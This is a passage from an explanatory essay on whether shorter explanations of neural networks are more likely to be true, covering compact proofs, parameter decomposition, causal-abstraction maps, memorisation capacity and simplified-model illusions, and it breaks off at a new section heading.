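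The strokes seem the most useful description. But these autoencoders described images rather than a network's activations, so the experiment shows that the method can find parts of pictures that look sensible. The calculation also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. At 5 bits per pixel, a thousand features would add about 65 bits per image when spread over MNIST's 60,000 training images. The paper does not claim that an autoencoder's features are the "true" factors behind the data, and whether they are real units of a network is a separate question.

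### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, so they don't have to choose a code for explanations. A shorter proof means the explanation saves more work, and a bound closer to the true accuracy means it leaves out less of what matters.

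The experiment used 151 small transformers, each trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has a single attention layer, in which the last position in the sequence draws information from all four positions in varying proportions. On average, the transformers answer correctly on 99.92 per cent of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

1. The researchers work out how the network does the task. They found that it pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. The largest number therefore dominates the output.
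2. They write a program that takes a network's weights and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy, using the explanation to skip work. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program assumes the worst.
3. They prove on paper that the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. If the explanation is wrong for some network, the bound may be uselessly low, but it will still be valid.
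4. They run the program on the trained network. The number of arithmetic operations serves as the length of the proof, and they compare the bound with the true accuracy.

Proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no work, while running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without any understanding. In Filan's podcast episode *40* (2025), Gross notes that checking half the inputs gives a bound of about half, so an explanation has to do better than this to be useful. Checking every input takes about a minute when each input is four numbers, but with 20 numbers it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

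| Proof | Estimated operations | Average lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick for adding two uneven quantities | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that this kind of network answers an input correctly if it answers certain simplified versions of that input correctly. Each simplified version contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 3, 9, 5, 7, it is enough to check sequences made from 9, 7 and 3 and from 9, 7 and 5. The number of cases to check is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the program also avoids repeating many calculations. It uses about four million times fewer operations than running every input.

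The sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation. For example, attention to a number depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence, so the program can treat all sufficiently small numbers together. This shortens the proof by about another factor of 16, but the bound drops because the explanation is only approximately true.

Gross and colleagues checked whether more faithful explanations give better bounds. Some proofs treat the table of attention strengths as the product of two lists, one for the last number and one for the number that receives attention. This approximation is close, since the part of the table with this form is about 620 times stronger than the next largest part. At the same proof length, networks that fit the approximation more closely got higher bounds. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the ratio between the strengths of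 these two parts accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in the bound.

Small errors are the main obstacle. The attention table is the product of several matrices, and a very short proof would simplify each one separately. It would then have to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way, which overstates the total error by orders of magnitude and reduces the bound on accuracy to almost nothing. Yet Gross tells Filan he thinks that keeping only the main part of the table improves the network's accuracy. An explanation that captures everything important can therefore still produce a low bound. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short account of why small errors don't build up, and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, also hopes to verify networks with mathematical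 explanations.

Gross thinks these proofs could also be used to grade automated interpretability systems. When researchers ask one language model to label another's neurons, they have difficulty telling whether the labels are right, but a system cannot easily fake a proof. So far the method has worked on very small networks without the MLP layers found in most transformers, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

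Also, the proofs shorten the record of running the network on every input, rather than the description of the network. A dictionary with more features than the network has neurons lengthens the description, but it can still shorten the record if each input uses only a few features.

### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for short descriptions of the weights instead of the activations. It writes the weights as a sum of components and tries to ensure that only a few matter for any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give it four aims:

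- The components add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- The components an input needs are enough to give the right output, whichever of the others are also present.
- Each component does something simple.

Two earlier versions of the method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition and its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, appeared in 2025. Researchers tested both mainly on toy networks and recovered mechanisms they already knew were there. Giving each component a full set of weights takes too much memory for larger networks, so the second version builds components from smaller parts. Each part responds to one direction in its input and adds to one direction in its output. For a 768 by 768 table of weights, each part takes 1,536 numbers to specify, compared with 589,824 for the full table.

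The 2026 version trains a second network to estimate how important each part is for a given token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 must stay at full strength, while a part with importance 0 may take any strength from zero to full, because it should not affect the output. During training, the method sets these strengths at random or uses an optimiser to find the settings that damage the output most, then adjusts the parts to reduce the damage. The search for worst-case settings is the main addition to the 2025 method.

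Penalties lower the importances and discourage parts that do several unrelated jobs. For example, over 1,000 tokens, a part with importance 1 on 500 of them has a frequency penalty of 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,484, before averaging over the tokens. If two parts each have importance 1 on 250 tokens, their penalties total about 3,986, so splitting one part into two can improve the score.

Without the tests at different strengths, a decomposition could score very well and explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that has a separate component for each training example, which reproduces the network's output on that example and has importance 0 on every other. One more component, with importance 0 everywhere, makes the components sum to the original weights. This decomposition needs only one component per example and makes no errors on the training data, yet someone could construct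 it without looking inside the network. But if we also turn on some of the supposedly unimportant components, they interfere and the output changes.

The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found 9,972 parts in use, and an average of 205 are needed for each token. The model's average prediction error rises from 2.71 to 2.84 when the unimportant parts have random strengths, and to 2.99 when each part's strength equals its importance. The original model had errors this large after about 27 and 9 per cent of its training, respectively, so the decomposition loses a good deal of what the model learned.

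The worst-case results are poorer. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging strengths for the supposedly unimportant parts, 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of these parts therefore matter a great deal. The researchers do not think a decomposition should withstand every such search, because an optimiser can line up tiny, normally harmless effects until they add up to a large one. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much resistance is enough.

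Other findings also suggest that the parts reflect something about the network. When the researchers varied the number of available parts over an eightfold range, the method kept using 6,500 to 7,000 of them. By contrast, transcoders, which replace a layer's computation with a sparse dictionary, used nearly all the extra entries they were given. The researchers also removed parts one at a time from an attention layer, and only one removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. They then edited a single part by hand to make the model complete emoticons with the letter "o". This worked, but they had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

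Decomposition also achieved a better balance of accuracy and sparsity than transcoders when each used its standard training method, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained and tested on matching objectives. The comparison therefore depends partly on which kind of error the score measures.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the length of a description of the weights "merely a proxy measure" for the length of a description of the computation. The two lengths differ because parts can interact. Suppose two parts contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron that computes max(0, z). Together they make the neuron output 1, but separately they would give 3 and 0. A list of the parts in use does not describe this interaction, and if many parts interact like this, the list may be short while the computation needs a long explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled general measure of how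 simple a part's computation is.

### The cost of understanding the parts

A short description of a computation may still be hard to understand. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis and colleagues therefore measure two quantities. The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to relate the parts to ideas the reader already has. The representation cost depends on the model and the chosen code, and the interpretation cost also depends on the reader.

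The parsimony criterion compares two ways of dividing a model into parts. A new division that takes fewer bits to represent gives a better explanation if and only if this saving is at least as large as any increase in the bits needed to interpret it. For example, replacing one complicated part with three simpler ones might save 500 bits of representation. The new division is then better if relating the three parts to familiar ideas takes 200 extra bits, but worse if it takes 700.

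The criterion follows from adding the two terms and rearranging, so it holds for every network. It is not known how often compressing a model also makes it easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues show that it always does, by their measure, if the code assigns shorter descriptions to whatever is easier to interpret. Building such a code requires knowing what people find easy, but the paper treats this term as subjective and concentrates on the other. It justifies such a code by conjecturing that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable model, though the formal results do not depend on this conjecture.

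The total is also only an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation. Suppose the total is 1,000 bits for one division and 800 for another. The shortest explanation could still be 500 bits for the first and 600 for the second.

Gauderis and colleagues also require the explanation of each part to be accurate enough to reconstruct what the part does, within some tolerance. If every reconstruction is exact, the combined reconstruction is exact too, but small errors can grow as they pass from one part to the next. If ten parts act in sequence and each doubles the error it receives before adding an error of its own of size ε, the final error is 1,023ε. A strict limit on the error each part adds may therefore still allow a large overall error. The same problem weakened the shortest proofs about the largest of four numbers.

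### High scores for wrong mechanisms

The networks that find the largest of four numbers also show that an explanation can score well while describing the wrong mechanism. Suppose someone says that such a network works like a knockout tournament, comparing the first two numbers, then the last two, and then the two winners. This explanation takes one sentence and predicts the network's output on about 99.9 per cent of inputs. A score that counts only errors in the output would rate it about as highly as the explanation based on attention. But these networks have one attention layer, and they compute the answer directly from all four numbers without first finding the larger of each pair, so a researcher could not change the answer by patching that intermediate result.

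The proof method handles this case better because a proof has to work with the network's actual weights, and the tournament does not make that work shorter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also observe that a useful bound generally requires an explanation of the internal causes. Even so, proofs do not always rank explanations by how much of the mechanism they capture. The cubic proof uses less of the mechanism than the sub-cubic proof and gets a much higher bound, but it is longer. Choosing between them requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for a shorter proof.

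Defenders of the view can reply that accuracy should include the network's internal steps and its response to interventions. The tournament explanation would then lose because it predicts the wrong result of a patch. This is a sensible change, but the interventions expose the wrong mechanism without any help from the preference for shortness. If two explanations predict every intervention so far equally well, the shorter one is better by definition, but that gives us no reason to expect it to predict the next intervention better. Expecting that requires a claim about which explanation is more likely to be true.

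## The view that simplicity is a working rule and not evidence

Some philosophers accept simplicity as a working rule but deny that shortness is in itself evidence of truth. When a short explanation and a long one have passed the same tests, they consider the short one more likely to be true only if something known about the subject supports it.

### Why simplicity needs background assumptions

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, argues in *Let's Razor Ockham's Razor* (1990) that no general principle makes simpler hypotheses more credible. Where simplicity seems to count as evidence, he thinks the support comes from an assumption about the particular subject. Evolutionary biologists, for example, often prefer family trees that require fewer changes. If two species share a trait, it may have evolved once, in a common ancestor, or separately in each species. If the trait has a 1 in 1,000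 chance of evolving in any one lineage, a single origin is 1,000 times more probable than two. But if both species live in conditions that produce the trait 90 per cent of the time, a single origin is only about 1.1 times more probable, so its simplicity is almost no evidence for it.

The same reasoning applies when we explain a network's behaviour by one component instead of two. If training seldom produces duplicates, the one-component explanation is much more probable before we test either. That advantage could disappear for networks trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random and so favours doing the same job in several places. On Sober's account, measurements of simplicity bias could justify preferring simple functions. But the measurements would then be the evidence, and the preference would extend only to networks similar to those measured.

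### People prefer simplicity even when it costs them accuracy

Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam’s razor guides human decision-making*, ran preregistered experiments with two tasks. Simplicity was relevant evidence in only one of them. In the first task, 202 participants saw two shapes and ten red dots. A computer had chosen one of the shapes with equal probability, picked a random position on it, and scattered the dots around that position. The participants had to say which shape the computer had chosen.

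In one version, the shapes were a single point and a line. If the dots are equally far from both, the point is the better answer, because many other positions on the line were less likely to produce those dots. Suppose a single dot, scattered with a standard deviation of 1, falls halfway between the point and the middle of the line. The odds favour the point by only about 1.04 to 1 if the line is one unit long, but by about 4 to 1 if it is ten units long. Both figures depend on every position on the line having been equally likely, which is the kind of background assumption Sober has in mind.

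Another 201 people saw the same kinds of display, but had to say which shape was closer to the centre of the dots. The other positions on the line no longer mattered, so a preference for the simpler shape could only cause mistakes. The researchers measured each preference on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 is the ideal strength for the first task.

| What makes a shape more complex | Preference against it when guessing the source | Preference against it when picking the closer shape |
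|---|---|---|
| More dimensions | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Best-fitting position at an edge | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Greater size | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Curvature near the best-fitting position | 2.21 | 2.27 |

The ideal figure in the last column is 0. 50 neural networks trained on the first task acquired preferences close to the ideal, while 50 trained on the second task had almost no preference of any of the four kinds.

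The participants judged dots, and researchers judging circuits may behave differently. The instructions also reduced the preference for the point over the line by about half. Still, the results suggest that people find simple explanations attractive even when simplicity is irrelevant, so a researcher's feeling that a short explanation must be right is poor evidence that it is. Some preference for simplicity was correct in the first task, but it improved even an ideal observer's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

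Simple explanations have advantages unrelated to whether they are true. *From Probability to Consilience* points out that they are easier to remember, teach and apply, and may lead to fewer mistakes when used.

### Fewer changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly gives a different justification in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* (2007). He argues that preferring simple hypotheses minimises the number of times an inquirer may have to change their mind before settling on the truth. This can hold even if simple hypotheses are no more probable than complex ones.

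Suppose a researcher wants to know how many components of a network contribute to some behaviour. Each component has a visible effect only on certain inputs, so the researcher discovers them one at a time and cannot predict how long the next will take to find. One strategy is to always answer with the number found so far. If the true number is three, the researcher starts at zero and changes their mind three times, to one, then two, then three.

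Now suppose the researcher answers "one" before finding any components. If none turns up for long enough, the researcher must switch to "zero", or they would never reach the truth if the number is zero. If a component then appears, they must switch back to "one". That makes two changes, while the simple strategy would have needed one. Whatever the true number is, guessing ahead of the evidence adds an avoidable change in the worst case.

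Kelly compares this to asking for directions in a small town. A local can tell a lost driver to head for the motorway without knowing where the driver wants to go, because that is the best way to start almost any long journey. The advice is useful but contains no information about the destination. In the same way, the researcher who answers "three" has followed the most efficient strategy but may still have missed ten components.

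Kelly's argument assumes that researchers can confirm an effect by finding it but can't rule one out by failing to find it. On the shapes task, a researcher could rule out further effects by trying all 81 inputs. A language model accepts far too many inputs for that, so the argument fits it better. The argument also requires agreement on what counts as an effect. Researchers who count neurons may disagree with those who count directions in activation space about which answer is simplest.

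### Simplicity among the explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold the opposite view, that simplicity is a reliable indicator of truth. They combine four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science into a framework of about a dozen virtues. They require a mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable and to describe a chain of causes. Among explanations that meet these conditions, they consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues. An explanation is fruitful if it predicts observations that were not available when it was devised.

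An explanation E is hard to vary if small edits to it only lower the value of

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and k(E) is a measure of its complexity. For example, suppose somebody rescues an explanation by adding an exception for names beginning with Q. If the exception takes 12 bits to state and improves the fit by 5 bits, the value falls by 7, so it was not worth adding. When k is description length, this is the two-part score with its sign reversed. Simplicity therefore counts twice in the framework, once by itself and once as part of being hard to vary.

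Their own example of a bad explanation is a complete record of a network's calculations on an input. The record is accurate, causal and falsifiable, but it is extremely long and predicts nothing new. It is a bad explanation because nobody can use it, not because anything in it is false, which supports the view that simplicity is a practical matter.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that they only claim simplicity makes an explanation more probable when all else is equal. They refer readers to a book by the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the case that virtues such as simplicity indicate truth. They also say that finding an appropriate measure of simplicity for interpretability is an open problem, although they prefer description length and Kolmogorov complexity to counting entities. Until researchers agree on a measure, the claim that simpler explanations are more often true is too vague to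 test.

### Choosing a language can reverse the ranking

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when exactly one of them is. We haven't tried it with both inputs at 0. Its output could depend on whether both inputs are 1, or on whether they match.

To compare their lengths, we can use a language with five symbols, p, q, NOT, OR and AND, at 3 bits each. We need no brackets if operations come before their inputs. The first explanation is "AND p q", which takes 9 bits. The shortest form of the second, that the inputs match, is "OR AND p q NOT OR p q", which takes 24 bits. If we replace AND with MATCH in this language, the second explanation becomes "MATCH p q", at 9 bits, and the first becomes "NOT OR NOT p NOT q", at 18 bits.

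| Explanation | Language with AND | Language with MATCH |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs are 1 | 9 bits | 18 bits |
| The inputs match | 24 bits | 9 bits |

The prior 2^(−length) favours "both inputs are 1" by 32,768 to 1 in the first language, and "the inputs match" by 512 to 1 in the second. Neither language is unreasonable. Setting both inputs to 0 would settle the question, but until we run that experiment, the ranking depends entirely on which language we use.

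Kolmogorov complexity reduces this problem for large objects. An object's complexity in any two programming languages differs by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object, because a program can begin by defining any words its language lacks. A difference of a few dozen bits rarely matters when one explanation is a million bits longer than its rival, but in the example it is more than enough to reverse the ranking. Anyone who wants a particular explanation to be the shortest can always design a language that has a single word for it.

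The physicist Luigi Scorzato replies to this last point in *On the Role of Simplicity in Science* (2013). He argues that critics can make any theory trivially short only by inventing concepts that nobody can measure. For instance, we could define a single quantity that encodes the whole future of a chaotic system and state the theory in one line, but no instrument could measure that quantity. If we take the shortest formulation that uses only measurable concepts, the result no longer depends on which language we started with.

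This reply works well for physics but less well for small examples or networks. Anyone can check whether two inputs are both 1 or whether they match, so requiring concepts to be measurable rules out neither. If we measure each explanation in whichever language makes it shorter, both come to 9 bits and we have no preference. Researchers can also read every activation in a network exactly, so they can compute almost any function of them that they choose to define. The requirement therefore excludes very little.

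### Matching any algorithm to any network

An alignment map, which turns a network's activations into variables, must be reversible so that researchers can turn the variables back into activations after a swap. The definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind these swaps, does not require the map to be linear or simple, so choosing one is much like choosing a language.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a requirement the method can confirm almost anything. If a network and an algorithm both solve a task, some alignment map makes them agree on every swap of values that real inputs can produce. The theorem has five assumptions:

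- It is possible to list the inputs one after another, as it is for texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. This is input-injectivity.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it. This is output-surjectivity.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave at least one spare in each layer.
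- The network solves the task.

The shapes task illustrates why the theorem holds. Suppose a trained network meets the assumptions, and we number the 81 inputs and pick a layer. Input-injectivity means that no two inputs share the same activations there, so the alignment map can translate the activations for input 5 into the code (5, 5, 5), those for input 40 into (40, 40, 40), and so on. We assign the first number to the variable "the first pair matches" and the second to "the second pair matches", and leave the third unused. Each number identifies an input, so it also determines whether the relevant pair matches in that input.

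Copying the first number from input 40 into input 5 gives (40, 5, 5). No input has this code, so we can choose which activations it translates back into. The algorithm computes its answer from the first pair of input 40 and the second pair of input 5. We choose activations that make the network give that answer, and output-surjectivity guarantees that some exist. We do the same for each of the 81³ − 81 = 531,360 mixed codes. Since activations are real numbers, there are always enough unused ones for every code. Interchange-intervention accuracy is then 100 per cent.

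We never needed to know how the network solves the task. It might have memorised all 81 answers. The map contains the right answer for every swap, and the network only has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to output both True and False.

The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy input-injectivity, if we ignore numerical rounding. A layer that keeps only the final answer would violate input-injectivity. Output-surjectivity can also fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though the paper cites evidence that this is rare in practice.

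### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one by comparing three options: leaving the individual neurons as they are, applying a linear map that in effect rotates the activations, and applying a non-linear map computed by a small reversible neural network.

One of their tasks, hierarchical equality, has the same structure as the shapes task but uses lists of four numbers instead of shapes. They trained a three-layer network to solve it almost perfectly. With non-linear maps, the algorithm that compares both pairs matched the network nearly perfectly in every layer, but with linear maps it matched much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. A researcher who used only linear maps might reasonably conclude that the network makes the comparisons early on and that the results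 are hard to isolate later. The most complex maps also scored over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

In practice, training did not find a map for every algorithm. One candidate algorithm copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step. It scored about 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. Further tests suggested that the network retains the necessary information but that the non-linear maps were too small to use it.

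The other main task was indirect object identification, which means choosing which of two names completes a sentence. For example, after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm chooses the name using one internal variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested the algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size.

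These random models do not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover them. The experiments show that a powerful map can supply an ability the network lacks. The map can recover the names and their order from the activations, compute the answer, and produce new activations that make the network output that answer.

A perfect score on a trained network is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm if an untrained network can also get a perfect score. The claim that some map aligns the network with the algorithm rules out almost nothing. Restricting the claim to linear maps, for example in the second layer, gives it content because it could then turn out to be false. This restriction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, not from causal abstraction. Some networks encode features non-linearly, and if this one encodes the relevant feature that way, a linear map may miss an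 algorithm that the network uses.

The same problem arose in an earlier dispute about probes, which are small models that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. A complex probe can learn the property on its own, while a simple one can miss information that is in the activations. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers proposed several remedies, including controls for memorisation and scoring probes by description length, but did not settle how to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy.

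### Simpler maps work as training proceeds

The same experiments are also the best argument against the view that simplicity is only a working rule. Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter Pythia model at several points during training. Eight-layer non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores throughout, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy, which began to rise after about 3,000 training steps.

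The map needed for a perfect match became measurably simpler during training. If a one-layer map succeeds on the trained model and fails on the random one, the map alone cannot explain the success, so training must have made the variable easier to find and change. The simple map's success is then evidence about the trained model, because the random model shows that such maps do not succeed automatically.

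This reply still depends on how we measure a map's complexity. The number of layers is a natural measure for one family of reversible networks, but another family might rank the maps differently. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues say the results make them lean towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument.

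Testing a map on held-out interventions can show that it is performing too much of the computation itself, without any measure of its complexity. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on entirely different names, its score was low. Maps had generalised well to new sentences with familiar names, so the usual test on new examples would not have revealed the problem. A linear map's continued high score on the new names would be better evidence that the network uses the algorithm than the map's simplicity alone.

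## The view that large networks are not simple and that simple explanations mislead

The disagreements so far have been about whether to prefer a short explanation when one is available, but a large network may have no explanation that is both short and accurate. On this view, a large network is complicated because its task is complicated, so a short explanation either leaves out most of what the network does or fails when the inputs change.

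### Short code and long weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. These lines specify the architecture, the objective (the measure of error that training reduces) and the learning rule (how the errors change the weights). People understand them well enough to teach them and adapt them to new problems. But the trained network uses millions of weights to distinguish cats from dogs, and nobody can briefly explain how.

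Lillicrap and Kording note that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. They contrast this with Go, for which nobody has found a similarly short list of rules despite many attempts to distil the game into books. They suggest that the rules of good Go are heavy-tailed, meaning that after we learn any small number of them, the remaining ones still matter a great deal. For example, if there were a million rules and the nth most useful one improved play in proportion to 1/n, the best 100 would give only 36 per cent of the total improvement, and the best 1,000 would give 52 per cent.

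They expect networks with human-like abilities to resemble Go because the world is full of facts that don't follow from other facts. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A network with human-like abilities has to store this much information about thousands of kinds of object, and a complete explanation of the network has to include it all. By 2019, researchers could not readily compress a good classifier of everyday photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and they could not understand even the compressed versions.

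Lillicrap and Kording doubt that we can summarize a brain or a network the way physicists describe a gas, by its temperature and pressure, without tracking its atoms. They argue that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime. The weights of a trained network are more like brain cells in this respect.

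Proponents of this view recommend studying how networks learn instead. "Train this architecture on these data" is a short description of a network, if we don't count the data. But to predict the result of a patch from this description, we would have to train the network and then run it, so the description explains the mechanism's origin but not how it works.

Lillicrap and Kording say somebody may find a language in which people could write a strong Go player or image classifier without training it, and they don't claim to have proved that no compact description exists. The handmade network that compares shapes shows that people can write a network without training it for a task with 81 inputs.

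### How much a network can memorise

Memorisation experiments provide an estimate of how long an accurate explanation may have to be. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random data. Such data contain no patterns to learn, so any information a network stores about them must be memorised.

1. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2,048 is 2^11, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704.
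2. They trained a network on these sequences for a million steps.
3. They calculated how many bits it would take to write out the same sequences with the trained network's help. If the network gives the right next token a probability of one half, that token takes 1 bit instead of 11.
4. They subtracted this number from the original number of bits. The difference is what the network has memorised.
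5. They repeated this with larger and larger datasets until the amount memorised stopped rising. The highest value is their estimate of the network's capacity.

For example, 10,000 sequences contain 7.04 million bits. If the network gave every correct token a probability of one half, encoding the sequences using its predictions would take 0.64 million bits, so the network would have memorised 6.4 million bits.

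The networks had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). Their capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 random sequences.

A fully accurate explanation of such a network cannot be much shorter than the information the network has memorised. Suppose the random training data take D bits to write out and the network has memorised M of them, so that someone with the network needs only D − M more bits to reconstruct the data. Someone with an explanation that reproduces all the network's predictions would also need only D − M more. If that explanation were much shorter than M bits, it and the remaining bits would together describe the random data in far fewer than D bits, which is almost never possible.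 A fully accurate explanation of the network with 6.86 million parameters, trained to capacity, therefore takes at least about 3 megabytes.

If the same rate holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, its capacity is

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits,

or 3.6 gigabytes. That is as much as about 7,000 novels of 500,000 characters each, with one byte per character. An explanation of that length would be no use to a human reader. The calculation assumes that the rate holds for a model 400 times larger than the largest one in the random-data experiments.

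The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li earlier found about 2 bits per parameter for networks that learned made-up facts, which would give 2 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter in a test with random labels, which would give about 0.8 gigabytes. All three figures are far more than a person could read and remember.

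### Capacity is an upper limit

A capacity is the most that a network could memorise from any dataset, and a particular network may have memorised much less. An 8-billion-parameter model that always outputs "the" has the same capacity as any other model of its design, but we can describe its behaviour completely in one sentence. (The measured figure may itself be too low, as Morris and colleagues note, because training may not find the weights that store the most.)

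A network can predict much of ordinary text from general patterns, which it cannot do with random tokens. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiments on web pages and found that when the data exceeded a network's capacity, the network memorised less about individual passages and began to predict new text better. With enough data, it reproduced passages from its training set about as often as passages it had never seen. Current language models train on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that trained on about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times its estimated capacity. Such a model presumably uses much of its capacity for patterns that occur in many documents.

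These patterns may still need a long description. "Paris is the capital of France" appears in many documents, so it counts as general knowledge here, but we can't work it out from the capitals of other countries. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. The capacity argument therefore shows that a large network can be too complicated for any explanation to be both short and complete. Whether a particular language model is that complicated depends on what it has learned.

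We can also shorten an explanation by separating the facts from the mechanism that uses them. "The network finds the country's name and looks up the capital" is one sentence, however many capitals the network has stored. If we already know the capital of Italy, that sentence would be enough to predict the effect of replacing France with Italy. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar division between compact principles and incompressible data, though they apply it to learning. Whether separating them this way works inside a trained network depends on whether one lookup mechanism handles most facts or many facts have their own mechanisms.

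### Simplified models on new data

A shorter, approximate explanation may be good enough if it predicts what the network will do in new situations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small two-layer transformers to match 20 types of bracket. After `[()`, for instance, the only correct closing bracket is `]`. The training data contained 200,000 sequences, with brackets nested up to ten deep.

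The networks seem to have learned a sensible method. The first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second layer uses this to find the most recent unmatched bracket. To find it, the second layer compares a list of numbers for the current position, called a query, with a list for each earlier position, called a key. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

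- They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most, a technique related to principal component analysis.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They made the network attend only to the single position with the best match, instead of spreading its attention over several.

The researchers put each simplified version back into the network and compared the resulting predictions with the original network's. On new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, four directions out of 32 were enough for nearly 100 per cent agreement. From this result alone, one could reasonably conclude that four numbers per position explain how the network finds the matching bracket.

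When the pattern itself was new, the original networks still chose almost every bracket correctly, but the simplified versions often disagreed with them. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the originals were correct about 75 per cent of the time. A simplified version with eight directions failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. The simplified numbers seem to record coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These are usually enough for familiar sequences, but the network also uses finer distinctions to handle new ones.

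The third simplification, attending to a single position, instead made the network look slightly better than it is. It matched the original in every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it made slightly fewer mistakes.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer networks trained on Java to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head at a time (a head is one of several attention units in a layer). The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though more deeply nested Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest where a network had to use one piece of information exactly, such as when repeating a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages.

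Researchers usually judge a simplification by how much of the variation in the activations it keeps, and these results show why that is a poor guide. A feature may account for little of the variation because it is rare in the training data, yet the network may depend on it in unusual cases. Including unusual cases when choosing the directions might reduce the gap, but only for the cases researchers anticipate.

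The same danger affects sparse autoencoders and other models that researchers study in place of the original. Barez and colleagues warn that such a stand-in may contain circuits that the original lacks. It may also miss circuits that the original has, so finding no "deception circuit" in it would not show that the original is safe.

### Explaining part of the performance

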